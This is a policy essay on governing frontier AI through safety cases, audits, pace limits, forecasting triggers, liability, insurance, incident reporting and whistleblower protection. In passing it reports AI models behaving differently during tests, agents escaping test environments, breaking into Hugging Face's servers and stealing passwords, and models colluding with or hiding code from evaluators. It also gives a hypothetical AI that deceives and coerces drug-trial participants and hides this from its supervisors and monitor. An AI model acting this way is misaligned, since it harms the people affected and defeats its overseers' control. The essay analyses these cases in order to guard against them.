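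Companies have also gamed tests. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that recognized an official emissions test and reduced pollution during it. On the road, some of these cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. AI models increasingly recognize tests too, and they can behave differently during them without being programmed to. European regulators responded to Volkswagen's cheating by adding tests on real roads. The equivalent for AI would be to examine records of what models do in ordinary work. The July break-ins suggest that these records would reveal many problems.

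Another objection is that the science is too young for fixed standards. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, accepts that early rules could be badly designed but argues that waiting for mature research could take decades. He wants companies to adopt rough safety practices early and revise them often, as they do with their products. On this approach, critics should ask how often a company revises its practices and whether it resolves the open questions it lists. Frequent revision is sensible for choosing tests but riskier for promises about when to stop, because several developers have used revisions to weaken those promises.

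### The safety case, from reactors to oil platforms

A safety case requires the developer to explain why the whole system is safe enough, whereas in a test the regulator decides what to look for. Everyone starts by presuming that the system is unsafe. An independent reviewer examines the developer's argument, and a regulator or board then decides whether to proceed. Developers can use whatever methods suit their systems, so the requirement goes out of date more slowly than a fixed test.

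Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). It extended them to offshore oil after the worst accident in that industry's history. On July 6, 1988, workers on Piper Alpha, a platform in the British North Sea, removed a safety valve from a pump for maintenance and covered the opening with a metal plate. The night shift did not know the valve was missing. When another pump failed, they started this one, and gas leaked out and exploded. The fire burst the large gas pipelines connected to the platform, and 167 people died.

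In 1990, a public inquiry led by the Scottish judge Lord Cullen found that the platform's system for tracking maintenance had broken down and that a government inspection shortly before the fire had been too superficial to reveal this. The rules dealt mostly with particular equipment, so a company could comply with them without working out what a fire beside its gas pipelines would do. Cullen recommended that every operator submit a safety case, and regulations introduced in 1992 made it illegal to run a platform unless the regulator had accepted one. The government also moved responsibility for offshore safety out of the department that promoted oil production, about two decades before the United States made a similar change after Deepwater Horizon.

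British waters have had no platform disaster on that scale since, but such disasters are rare. The national commission on Deepwater Horizon had somewhat better evidence. From 2004 to 2009, offshore workers died more than four times as often per hour worked in American waters as in European ones, although many of the same companies operated in both. The commission recommended that the United States adopt something like the North Sea approach. However, these death rates mostly measure occupational safety, and the two regions differ in more than their safety cases.

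Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners think they do.

The standard criticism of safety cases is that they can become what engineers call "paper safety", documents that confirm what everyone already believes. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. An official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people involved in the safety case had treated it as a formality because they assumed the plane was safe after more than thirty years of flying. They missed the danger from fuel leaking near a hot pipe.

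Defenders of safety cases reply that this one was badly made, and that a good one starts during design and changes as engineers learn. That is fair, but a regulator needs enough expertise to tell a good safety case from a bad one. If it lacks that expertise, a long document may make it more confident without making anyone safer.

### What a frontier developer would have to argue

Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to safety cases in their safety frameworks. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute have written partial examples, and Buhl and colleagues sketch what a simple one could contain. No government yet requires a frontier developer to have a safety case accepted before release.

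| Part | What the developer sets out | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The system, users and safeguards that the argument covers | A model open to anyone with a free account, with an AI assistant that flags suspected misuse to staff |
| Objective | How much risk is acceptable | Less than a 1 in 10 million chance a year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people |
| Argument | Claims that together show the system meets the objective | The model could not cause such harm even if it tried |
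| Evidence | Support for each claim | Test results, simulated attacks by outsiders, and forecasts of how far users could improve the model |

The sketch also allows for about a year of expected improvement in how people use the model, after which the developer must write a new case.

A safety framework only describes what a company will do. A safety case would also have to justify the framework, for instance by explaining why a model below a certain capability threshold is safe enough to release.

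The argument in the sketch works only for weak models. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, so OpenAI could hardly claim that such a model is unable to carry out a serious cyberattack. It would have to argue instead that its safeguards would stop the model, or that the model would not use its abilities that way. Buhl and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody yet knew how to establish this reliably for more dangerous systems, and the events of 2026 give little reason to think developers can do so now.

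A developer could not show that its risk met the objective of 1 in 10 million a year from its safety record alone, because that would take about 30 million years without an accident at the usual 95 percent confidence. It would have to estimate the risk by combining the probabilities of separate failures, as nuclear engineers do. If a model attempted something catastrophic once in ten years, three independent safeguards that each failed one time in a hundred would just meet the objective. If a shared flaw made two of them always fail together, the risk would be a hundred times higher.

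Feakins and colleagues make the more basic criticism that most AI safety cases so far concern the moment of release and rest on the developer's failure to find anything wrong. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and the final tests are only one part of the argument for its safety. Feakins and colleagues want AI developers to consider hazards before training, for instance whether a new design would make a model's reasoning harder to read. For preventing accidents, this is probably the most useful change proposed to AI safety cases, because it covers the stages before release.

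Today's evidence can support a safety case for a limited system in a limited setting. For a frontier model with broad access to other systems, an honest reviewer would probably have to judge the safety case incomplete. A regulator would then have to refuse permission or accept a lower standard. The AI Futures Project estimates that a safety-case regime could cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 40 percent, but this estimate depends on assessors being willing to refuse.

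### Audits, inspectors and access

An auditor checks whether a company does what it says and whether that is good enough. The main benefit is finding faults sooner, though a company that expects an audit may also do more safety work. Inspectors can also punish companies, and randomized studies of workplace inspections suggest that this can change behavior. For AI, Illinois will require yearly audits of large developers from 2028, and the White House Accord includes a voluntary promise of outside audits.

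Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, set out what auditors would need to see:

- the inside of the model and how the company trained it;
- how the company divides its computing power;
- records of safety decisions;
- staff, in interviews.

One proposal would extend audits to models in internal use as well as products, and would make findings lapse automatically once the facts behind them change. A model can change within days, so a yearly report may describe a system that no longer exists.

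The paper also grades audits into four levels by how much confidence each deserves. The lowest matches the best current practice and relies heavily on what the company tells the auditor. The second uses more private information and examines the company as a whole, and the paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. The paper acknowledges that the top two levels are not yet feasible, even though some of its many contributors work for organizations that assess AI companies and so have an interest in more auditing.

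The usual objection to audits is that auditors go easy on the companies that pay them. A field experiment supports both the objection and a remedy. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes the experiment, run with the state regulator in Gujarat, India, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a random group of factories, the regulator instead assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of the readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

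Anthropic suggests similar measures for AI in its framework, including a common industry fund, public ratings of evaluators and random assignment in high-stakes cases. The Gujarat experiment supports central payment and random assignment, but only in combination with rechecks, and it did not test public ratings. The rechecks would be hard to copy for AI. A second auditor can measure a chimney's emissions again, but two competent evaluators could disagree about whether a model is deceptive, and no instrument would settle the disagreement. Brundage and colleagues would add a body that audits the auditors, modeled on the one Congress created for accountants after the Enron fraud. Khan asks whether private auditors are necessary when there are only about five frontier developers. Government staff could do the work without depending on the companies for income.

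Companies also worry about trade secrets. Letting a few auditors read sensitive material on the company's premises, under strict confidentiality, partly addresses this. Amodei goes further and wants evaluators to work inside the company permanently, with the same access as an employee. The aim, as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, is to check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to this arrangement. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have let evaluators in but have not given them everything an employee sees, largely to protect intellectual property.

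Amodei compares embedded evaluators to bank supervisors. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved findings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks had. According to the Federal Reserve's own review, when supervisors did find problems, they failed to make the bank fix them quickly enough. An evaluator inside OpenAI in June 2026 might well have understood the agents' message board better than the on-call staff did, but would have needed the power to stop the test, or influence over someone who had that power, to prevent the break-in.

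### Limits on the pace of development

A pace limit directly restricts how fast AI capabilities grow, so that safety research has time to catch up. No country has one for AI. The nearest American precedent is a pause in biology research. In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the government stopped new funding for certain experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It lifted the pause in December 2017, when it had a new review process. The pause shows that a government can halt a narrow line of research and restart it under conditions. But it worked by withholding public money, and private investors pay for frontier AI.

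The most detailed proposal from a developer is in Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a company that had trained a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to build the next one, except for safety work, and an agency could extend the wait. Regulators could also block the training, release or internal use of a model that passed a capability threshold without a matching improvement in safety. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power but does not say where the thresholds should be.

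Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the wait as an experiment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this absurdly short and compares it to slowing down slightly in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver should stop.

Häggström supposes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of models separate today's systems from a critical level of danger. A 14-day wait for each generation would then add 84 days in total, and waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months. In Gan's scenario, a common rule that delays the takeoff by up to 12 months lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 47 percent, so the longer waits could matter a great deal. These totals are upper limits, because a company could keep using its previous model for capability research while it waited. Companies would also have to use the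 time well. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* lists Amodei's priorities for it as better operations, alignment, testing and research into what happens inside models.

Others think slowing down is too weak a response. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), Representative Greg Casar argues for banning AI "too powerful for humans to control". Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, thinks a full stop is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build such systems first.

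Rivalry between governments is the largest practical obstacle to either policy. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, from the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, reports that President Trump dismissed the slowdown by saying "whoever wins AI wins", while China's Global Times called the plan an attempt to hold China back. In reply, Amodei proposes combining a pace limit with tighter controls on chip exports and on China's remote access to data centers. That might preserve an American lead during the delay, but it would also make Chinese cooperation less likely.

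### Forecasts as a trigger

Capability thresholds have another weakness, which is that a company may learn that a model has passed one only after training it. Abaluck (2026), in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, proposed in June that regulators act on predicted danger instead. The plan works as follows:

1. A government agency or its contractor builds several forecasting systems from different AI models.
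2. Each gets read-only access to every frontier developer's code, training runs and research notes.
3. Each separately estimates the chance of specific disasters within 1, 3, 6 and 12 months if the developer carries on as planned.
4. If the combined estimate passes a set limit, the developer must pause while people conduct a thorough audit.
5. Work resumes when the forecast risk of resuming has fallen and stayed down for a fixed period.

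The last step addresses the common complaint that nobody says how a pause would end. The plan also covers training and internal research, which a release licence would not.

Each forecast would have to be as precise as a betting contract. Abaluck's example is the chance that, if OpenAI releases a future GPT-7 without stronger biological safeguards before June 2028, an incident to which the model substantially contributes kills at least a million people within the following year. That example concerns misuse, and a forecast of an accident would need an equally exact definition of losing control.

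Abaluck does not claim AI can do this yet. The best models now forecast about as well as the median member of the public and worse than "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. Human experts would therefore supplement the systems at first. Abaluck would check the systems' forecasts of frequent events, such as release dates, test scores and minor security incidents.

Success on common events would be weak evidence of skill on rare ones. Forecasts are usually graded by Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A system that put a true 1 percent risk at 0.1 percent would worsen its expected score by only 0.000081. The gap between two AI models that Abaluck compares, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, is 0.015, about 185 times larger. A system could therefore rank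 among the best and still be wrong about the probability of a catastrophe by a factor of ten. If a forecast triggers a pause, nobody learns whether the catastrophe would have happened without it.

The systems would hold every company's secrets, so Abaluck would run them on machines with no outgoing network connection and release only the probabilities and sealed records for the regulator. AI models might collude with their evaluators or hide code from them. Keeping the evaluators' identities secret and using models from different sources would help, but Abaluck concedes that nobody can entirely prevent models from hiding things.

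The limit is a political choice. Abaluck says a risk of extinction above 10 percent within a year, equivalent to a hazard of just under 0.9 percent a month, would clearly demand action, and leaves lower limits for separate study. Many people would want to stop at a much lower risk. For now, the proposal is most promising as a source of early warnings that officials weigh with other evidence, and it is not ready to be used to shut down a company automatically.

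### What experts expected to work

Experts disagree about these measures partly because they are answering different questions. For the RAND study *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) questioned 24 US-based experts in AI technology and policy in January and February 2025. The experts assessed 11 categories of legal and policy measures that might lead developers to make a catastrophe less likely. The study used the Delphi method, so the panel judged the same questions in three rounds and members could reconsider their answers.

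The panel judged most categories to be of uncertain desirability and feasibility, and by the last round it had become more doubtful that most were feasible. It considered voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks the most promising, and mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors the least. The panel also thought comprehensive federal action unlikely within five to ten years. Romanosky and colleagues therefore suggest concentrating on what states, companies and private groups can do without federal action, including well-designed disclosure programs and legal protection for researchers who look for faults.

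This is poor evidence that mandatory audits would fail to reduce risk. An effective rule can end up near the bottom of such a ranking if Congress will never pass it. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) asked 76 experts a narrower question, whether each of 27 measures would be effective and technically feasible. The three that stood out were outside audits before release, risk assessments before release, and the sharing of incident reports and security information. Both panels could be right, because an audit can be technically feasible even if Congress won't require it.

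Voluntary standards leave competitive pressure in place, so the RAND panel's preference for them looks weaker if competition is a large part of the danger. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a Delphi study of 272 experts, competitive dynamics were among the five risks with the most severe expected harms.

The RAND experts also finished their work before most of the evidence existed. No American state had a frontier safety law in force, the break-ins of 2026 had not happened, and the head of a leading developer had not yet asked for regulators with the power to block training. The experts' doubts about Congress have held up, since it had passed no frontier safety law by December 2026. But Illinois has enacted the kind of mandatory audit they ranked near the bottom, and they ranked voluntary promises near the top, which several developers have since weakened.

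## Liability, insurance and incident reporting

A government that doesn't require approval before release can still make AI developers pay for the harm they cause and report what goes wrong. Both methods leave companies to choose their own precautions, so officials need less technical knowledge than they would for licensing. Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability should be the main way to govern AI, with direct rules only where it falls short.

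### Negligence and strict liability

Under a negligence rule, a company pays for harm it causes only if it failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays however careful it was. American courts mostly apply negligence, but they apply strict liability to uncommon activities that endanger others even when done carefully. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil gives blasting with dynamite and keeping a tiger as examples, and puts frontier AI development in the same class.

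Courts judge reasonable care partly by what other companies do, but following common practice is not a complete defense. In a 1932 case, American judges held a tugboat's owner responsible for lost cargo because the boat had no working radio. Many tugs had none, but a radio cost little compared with the cargo. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that voluntary AI safety standards already carry some legal force, because a court can treat them as evidence of what a reasonable developer would do.

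Under negligence law, a developer has little reason to go beyond established practice, and there is no established way to make very capable AI safe. Weil prefers strict liability because a developer that must pay for every accident gains from discovering new precautions. Strict liability also means that a jury doesn't have to decide what counts as careful training.

The European Commission abandoned a proposed AI Liability Directive in early 2025. A separate directive, which member states must apply from December 9, 2026, extends strict liability for defective products to software, including AI. That directive probably doesn't cover an accident with a model the developer never supplied to anyone.

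### Companies that cannot pay

Both rules depend on the company being able to pay. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows how a company's reasons to be careful are weaker when it is judgment-proof, meaning that it cannot pay in full for the harm it causes. A developer worth $1 trillion can lose at most $1 trillion, whether it causes $1 trillion or $10 trillion of harm.

Suppose that the $10 trillion disaster has a 2 percent chance of happening, and that a $15 billion precaution would halve it. The precaution saves the public an expected $100 billion. Under strict liability it saves the developer only $10 billion, so the developer would not take it. Under negligence, a developer that takes the precaution owes nothing even if the disaster happens. This saves it an expected $20 billion, so it would take the precaution. If the precaution cost $30 billion, the developer would refuse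 it under either rule, even though the public would still save an expected $100 billion.

A negligence rule can therefore produce more care than strict liability when a company cannot pay damages in full, which counts against Weil's preference for strict liability. But the rule works only if the developer can predict which precautions a court will expect. It also lets a careful developer ignore the remaining 1 percent risk, which amounts to an expected $100 billion of harm to others, so the developer may go ahead with a project worth much less than that.

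Weil accepts that ordinary damages fail in the worst cases. A court cannot collect from a bankrupt company, and a sufficiently destructive accident might leave no working courts or, if it killed everyone, nobody to bring a claim.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil proposes that courts charge for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. When an AI system causes a smaller harm in a way that could easily have been much worse, the court would add punitive damages, on top of compensation, to cover the larger risk.

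In Weil's example, an AI system running a trial of a risky drug cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces participants and hides this from its human supervisors and from the AI system that monitors it. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. The court also finds that using the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected harm of $2 billion. That $2 billion would be divided among the participants, giving each an extra $20 million.

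An award of $2 billion is the right amount only if every developer that takes such a risk ends up in court. If only one in ten does, developers as a group pay for a tenth of the danger they create, and the award would have to be $20 billion to make up the difference. Awards of that size would bring back the problem of companies that cannot pay.

The proposal also faces legal obstacles. American courts normally require malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of more than nine times the compensatory damages would be constitutional. In Weil's example the ratio is 200 to 1. A legislature could remove the malice or recklessness requirement more easily than the constitutional limit. Trout also argues in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) that such awards would send developers an indirect and noisy signal, which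 might not make them much more careful.

A developer might also learn to prevent small, embarrassing failures without reducing the risk of catastrophe. Weil concedes this in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, and wants damages to depend heavily on how far preventing the smaller harm would also prevent the larger one. This is hard for a jury to judge, but Weil replies that regulators have to estimate the same risks with less evidence, because they decide before anything has failed.

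Liability cannot cover the harm that developers cause by pushing one another to move faster. Weil imagines that Meta releases an open model, Chinese developers learn from it, and OpenAI responds by moving faster and releasing a system that hurts people. No court would hold Meta responsible for that harm. Gan's model of the AI race also suggests that charging developers for the danger they create for the industry would leave much of the risk.

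### Whether lawsuits could replace rules

Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* compares liability and regulation by asking who knows more about the danger, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run. Liability works well for ordinary AI failures because developers understand their models better than officials do, and courts need to act only when something has gone wrong. For catastrophes, companies' inability to pay for the harm is a decisive reason to have regulation as well. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, finds that using both is generally better than using either alone.

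Lawsuits are also a poor way to learn about accidents. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Ball points out that most American injury cases end in dismissal or settlement, so few establish the facts or set a precedent. Unpredictable liability can drive insurers away too. By the 1980s, towns, day-care providers, and makers of vaccines and aircraft were struggling to afford insurance, and some could not get it at all.

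### When insurers prevent accidents

Compulsory insurance could make a company pay in advance for harm that it could not afford afterwards. An insurer that expects claims to average $50 million a year must charge at least that much. Few judgment-proof companies would buy full cover voluntarily. If the $1 trillion developer bought $10 trillion of cover, nine-tenths of its premium would pay for losses that bankruptcy would otherwise let it escape. According to Harvard College's (2026) summary for a talk, Weil's framework includes compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities.

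Insurance can also make a company less careful. Shavell imagines an electric utility worth $200 million that must buy $1 billion of cover for a nuclear plant. The utility no longer has its own $200 million at stake, and if the insurer cannot tell how well it trains its operators, better training does not lower the premium. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) likewise finds that compulsory cover tends to improve care when insurers can observe it and weaken care when they cannot.

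*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) collects examples of insurance improving safety and of insurance weakening it. Trout works for an AI insurer, which did not fund the research. American car insurers jointly pay for an institute that crash-tests vehicles. In one study, drivers who agreed to let their insurers monitor them became 30 percent safer. Insurance against catastrophic pollution, such as leaks from waste storage tanks, also seems to reduce accidents, but insurance against small, frequent pollution has sometimes made companies less careful.

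Whether insurers reduce risk depends largely on how much they have at stake and whether prevention is their cheapest option. They pay most attention to policies above about $100 million, and specialized insurers can afford their own engineers. Insurers do less to prevent harm when fighting claims costs less. Some cyber insurers, for example, have helped clients hire lawyers who bury damaging information. Insurers also have trouble preventing harm when claims arrive late. Asbestos victims sued decades after their exposure, when a higher premium could no longer change what the companies had done.

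Existing insurance policies probably cover most of the AI failures seen so far, such as invented facts and copyright violations. These policies almost always exclude war, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. Trout estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for one company. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay that much themselves. In 2025, Trout thought that OpenAI and several smaller developers might not be able to, although OpenAI has grown a great deal since. None of these companies could pay for harm in the tens of trillions of dollars.

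Trout proposes requiring a few leading developers to carry at least $2 billion of cover against named catastrophic risks. They could not use their own insurance subsidiaries, so they would have a strong reason to found a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. For a few hundred million dollars of cover, ordinary insurers might charge 6 to 10 percent of the limit each year, which would be $18 million to $30 million for a $300 million policy. Trout expects most of them would refuse to provide more than about $500 million.

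A specialized insurer would have the money and the motive to inspect developers closely. But a $2 billion coverage limit would pay for only 0.02 percent of a $10 trillion disaster. Trout argues that raising the limit beyond some level of damage would add little to anyone's safety work. This is plausible if the same precautions prevent both a $2 billion accident and a $10 trillion one, but doubtful for a model that behaves well until it can escape control, because by then the insurer would have paid no claims and might have lowered the premium.

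The best evidence that insurers can judge the risk of rare disasters comes from nuclear power. A 1981 study used premiums to calculate that insurers expected serious damage to a reactor's core about once in 400 years of operation. The government's 1975 estimate was once in 20,000 years, and a later review of actual accidents found that the insurers' estimate was more accurate. They may have benefited from hindsight, since the accident at Three Mile Island happened in 1979. Insurers have done much worse with dangers they had not thought of. Before September 11, 2001, many included terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge.

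For harm that no private insurer could cover, Trout's 2024 paper proposes that the government act as insurer of last resort and charge developers a premium based on the risk they create. A developer that created a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of $10 trillion of harm would owe $1 billion a year. Neither damages nor insurance could be paid after an extinction, so for the worst risks the premium would in effect be a tax on creating the risk, which would influence developers before any accident. The size of the tax would depend heavily on the risk estimate, and two estimates for nuclear reactors differed by a factor of fifty.

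### The Price-Anderson Act

American nuclear power has combined compulsory insurance with limited liability for almost seventy years. In the 1950s, utilities largely refused to build reactors without affordable cover, which insurers did not offer. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to encourage private investment by capping what plant owners could owe the public, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. Owners now pay for harm outside the plant in several steps:

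1. Private insurers cover the first $500 million at each site.
2. If that is not enough, the owners of all large reactors share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. With 95 reactors in the pool, this provides about $15 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025).
3. Owners can then owe up to 5 percent more, or about $7.9 million per reactor, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance* explains. The total comes to a little over $16 billion.
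4. Congress decides whether to provide anything beyond that.

Morgan Lewis' *Congress Gives 40-Year Extension for Price-Anderson Nuclear Liability Framework* (2024) reports that the Price-Anderson Act now runs until the end of 2065. Environment America's *Feds extend nuclear power subsidy* points out that the Fukushima disaster had already cost more than $90 billion, over five times the size of the Act's compensation pool.

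Trout defends a similar cap for AI in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024). Developers would be strictly liable for catastrophes up to a limit, and victims could claim only from developers, not from other companies involved. Trout argues that the limit would not make developers much less careful, because bankruptcy already limits what a company can lose.

That reply is weaker for a rich company. A utility worth $20 billion that owned one reactor would contribute only about $166 million to the shared layers after an accident at its own plant, and its competitors would pay nearly all the rest. It would still lose the reactor, which probably gives it a stronger reason to be careful than anything it would owe its neighbors.

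Nuclear plant owners share the bill for a large accident, which gives them a reason to watch one another. A company with ten reactors could owe more than $1.5 billion for an accident at someone else's plant. If five AI developers created a pool of $15 billion, each could owe $3 billion for a rival's accident. But each would pay only a fifth of the pool's bill for its own accident, so careless members should pay more. American Nuclear Insurers, which provides the first layer of nuclear cover, inspects plants and adjusts its premiums accordingly, but shares in the second, pooled layer are equal however safe a plant is.

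The forum post *Insurance in Safety-Critical Industries* describes another kind of cap, used in the American rules for commercial space launches. The company buys insurance up to a limit that the FAA sets, and the government may pay the next $1.5 billion, adjusted for inflation. The company is responsible for anything above that, so it remains liable for the worst outcomes, at least on paper.

Weil rejects the Price-Anderson Act as a model for AI because officials know how to make reactors safe, while nobody knows which rules would make arbitrarily capable AI safe. The objection seems right about the Act's liability cap. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can make up for a weak financial incentive to prevent accidents by ordering a plant to shut down. A country that capped AI developers' liability without creating a similar regulator would copy only the part of the arrangement that benefits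 the industry.

### How aviation got people to report

The threat of lawsuits and fines gives people a reason to hide mistakes as well as to prevent them. Aviation reduced this problem by keeping much of its learning from mistakes separate from punishment.

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Its pilots had misunderstood their clearance from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

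The FAA started a national reporting program in 1975, but pilots hesitated to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which cannot punish pilots, began collecting the reports instead. Its staff remove identifying details before sharing the reports. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, but the protection does not cover crimes or accidents. NASA has received about two million reports.

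Evidence from Denmark suggests that fear discourages people from reporting incidents. Danish air traffic controllers used to file roughly 15 reports a year. In 2001 a new law made reporting compulsory, kept the reports confidential and protected the people who filed them. Controllers filed more than 900 in the first year, and so large a jump must mostly reflect more reporting rather than more danger. The law changed several things at once, so the increase doesn't show how much each contributed.

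The National Transportation Safety Board, which has been independent of the Department of Transportation since 1975, investigates aviation accidents. It determines the probable cause and recommends changes, but it cannot write rules or impose fines. Plaintiffs cannot use its accident reports as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, although they can use the underlying facts. Manufacturers and airlines supply experts to its investigations, which gives investigators knowledge they need but also lets companies with a stake in the findings take part.

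It is harder to tell how many crashes these arrangements have prevented. The FAA says aviation's joint safety group, along with new aircraft and rules, cut the risk of death on American commercial flights by 83 percent between 1998 and 2008, but nobody can separate the effect of shared information from the rest. Madsen and colleagues found that airlines learn from one another's accidents, which is some evidence that sharing information helps prevent crashes.

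### What AI developers must report

California, New York and the European Union have each created a duty to report serious AI incidents.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025; enforceable from August 2026 |
| Who reports | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Makers of models with systemic risk |
| To whom | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office |
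| What | Injuries from loss of control or stolen model weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception of the developer | A similar list | Deaths; serious harm to health, property or the environment; major disruption of infrastructure; violations of fundamental rights |
| How fast | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | Without undue delay |

The EU's voluntary code of practice adds reporting deadlines of 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths and 15 for most other serious harm.

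American reporting duties miss many of the incidents that would be most useful to learn from. A model that escapes its test environment and steals passwords, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, may injure nobody. California's provision on models that deceive their developers also exempts tests designed to provoke deception. The exemption is reasonable, since developers would otherwise have to report every successful test. But a company and the state could easily disagree about what a particular hacking test was designed to provoke.

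Europe's list is broader, and the code covers cyberattacks without requiring an injury, but the Act exempts testing before a model goes on the market, which may exclude the same incidents. Kierans and colleagues warn that companies may use their most advanced systems internally for long periods, with wide permissions and where regulators can't see them. California partly addresses this by requiring large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

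California's 15-day reporting deadline starts only when the developer discovers an incident, and Anthropic took about three months to notice its models' first break-ins. Requiring developers to search the records of high-risk tests would speed up reporting more than a shorter deadline would.

Other developers may not learn much from the incident reports California collects, because the state keeps them confidential and will publish a yearly anonymous summary from 2027. Confidentiality protects trade secrets, but if a contractor's test environment has a fault, the summary could arrive months too late to warn the contractor's other customers. NASA can alert the aviation industry to a hazard without naming the pilot who reported it, and an AI reporting office could do the same. AI has no equivalent of the National Transportation Safety Board, so a company may be the main investigator of its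 own accident.

Developers would probably report more near misses if the law protected the reports from use in fines and lawsuits, as aviation law partly does. The protection should cover only the report, not liability for the harm, because otherwise a company could avoid paying victims by reporting the harm first. Strict liability would fit fairly well with this protection, because a developer that has to pay regardless of fault loses less by admitting that it was careless.

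### Protection for whistleblowers

When a company decides not to report an incident, outsiders may learn of it only from its staff, and contracts can discourage staff from speaking out. In May 2024, journalists revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticize the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the terms.

California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees who warn about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. These employees may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and tell the person who made the report each month what the company has done about it. An employee who wins a lawsuit over retaliation can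 recover legal fees.

This protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who notices that agents have escaped a test might not qualify, and neither would a contractor who runs the test. California's general labor law protects employees who report violations of law, but it is little help if the dangerous conduct was legal. New York relies on its general law, which covers contractors and protects people who report a substantial and specific danger to the public. The European Union's whistleblower rules also protect contractors, and have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

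People may stay silent even when they have the right to speak, as Boeing employees who represented the FAA apparently did about the MCAS simulator test. AI laws could go beyond protecting people who choose to report and require a named safety officer to tell the regulator when a model escapes its controls, even if the company's executives object.
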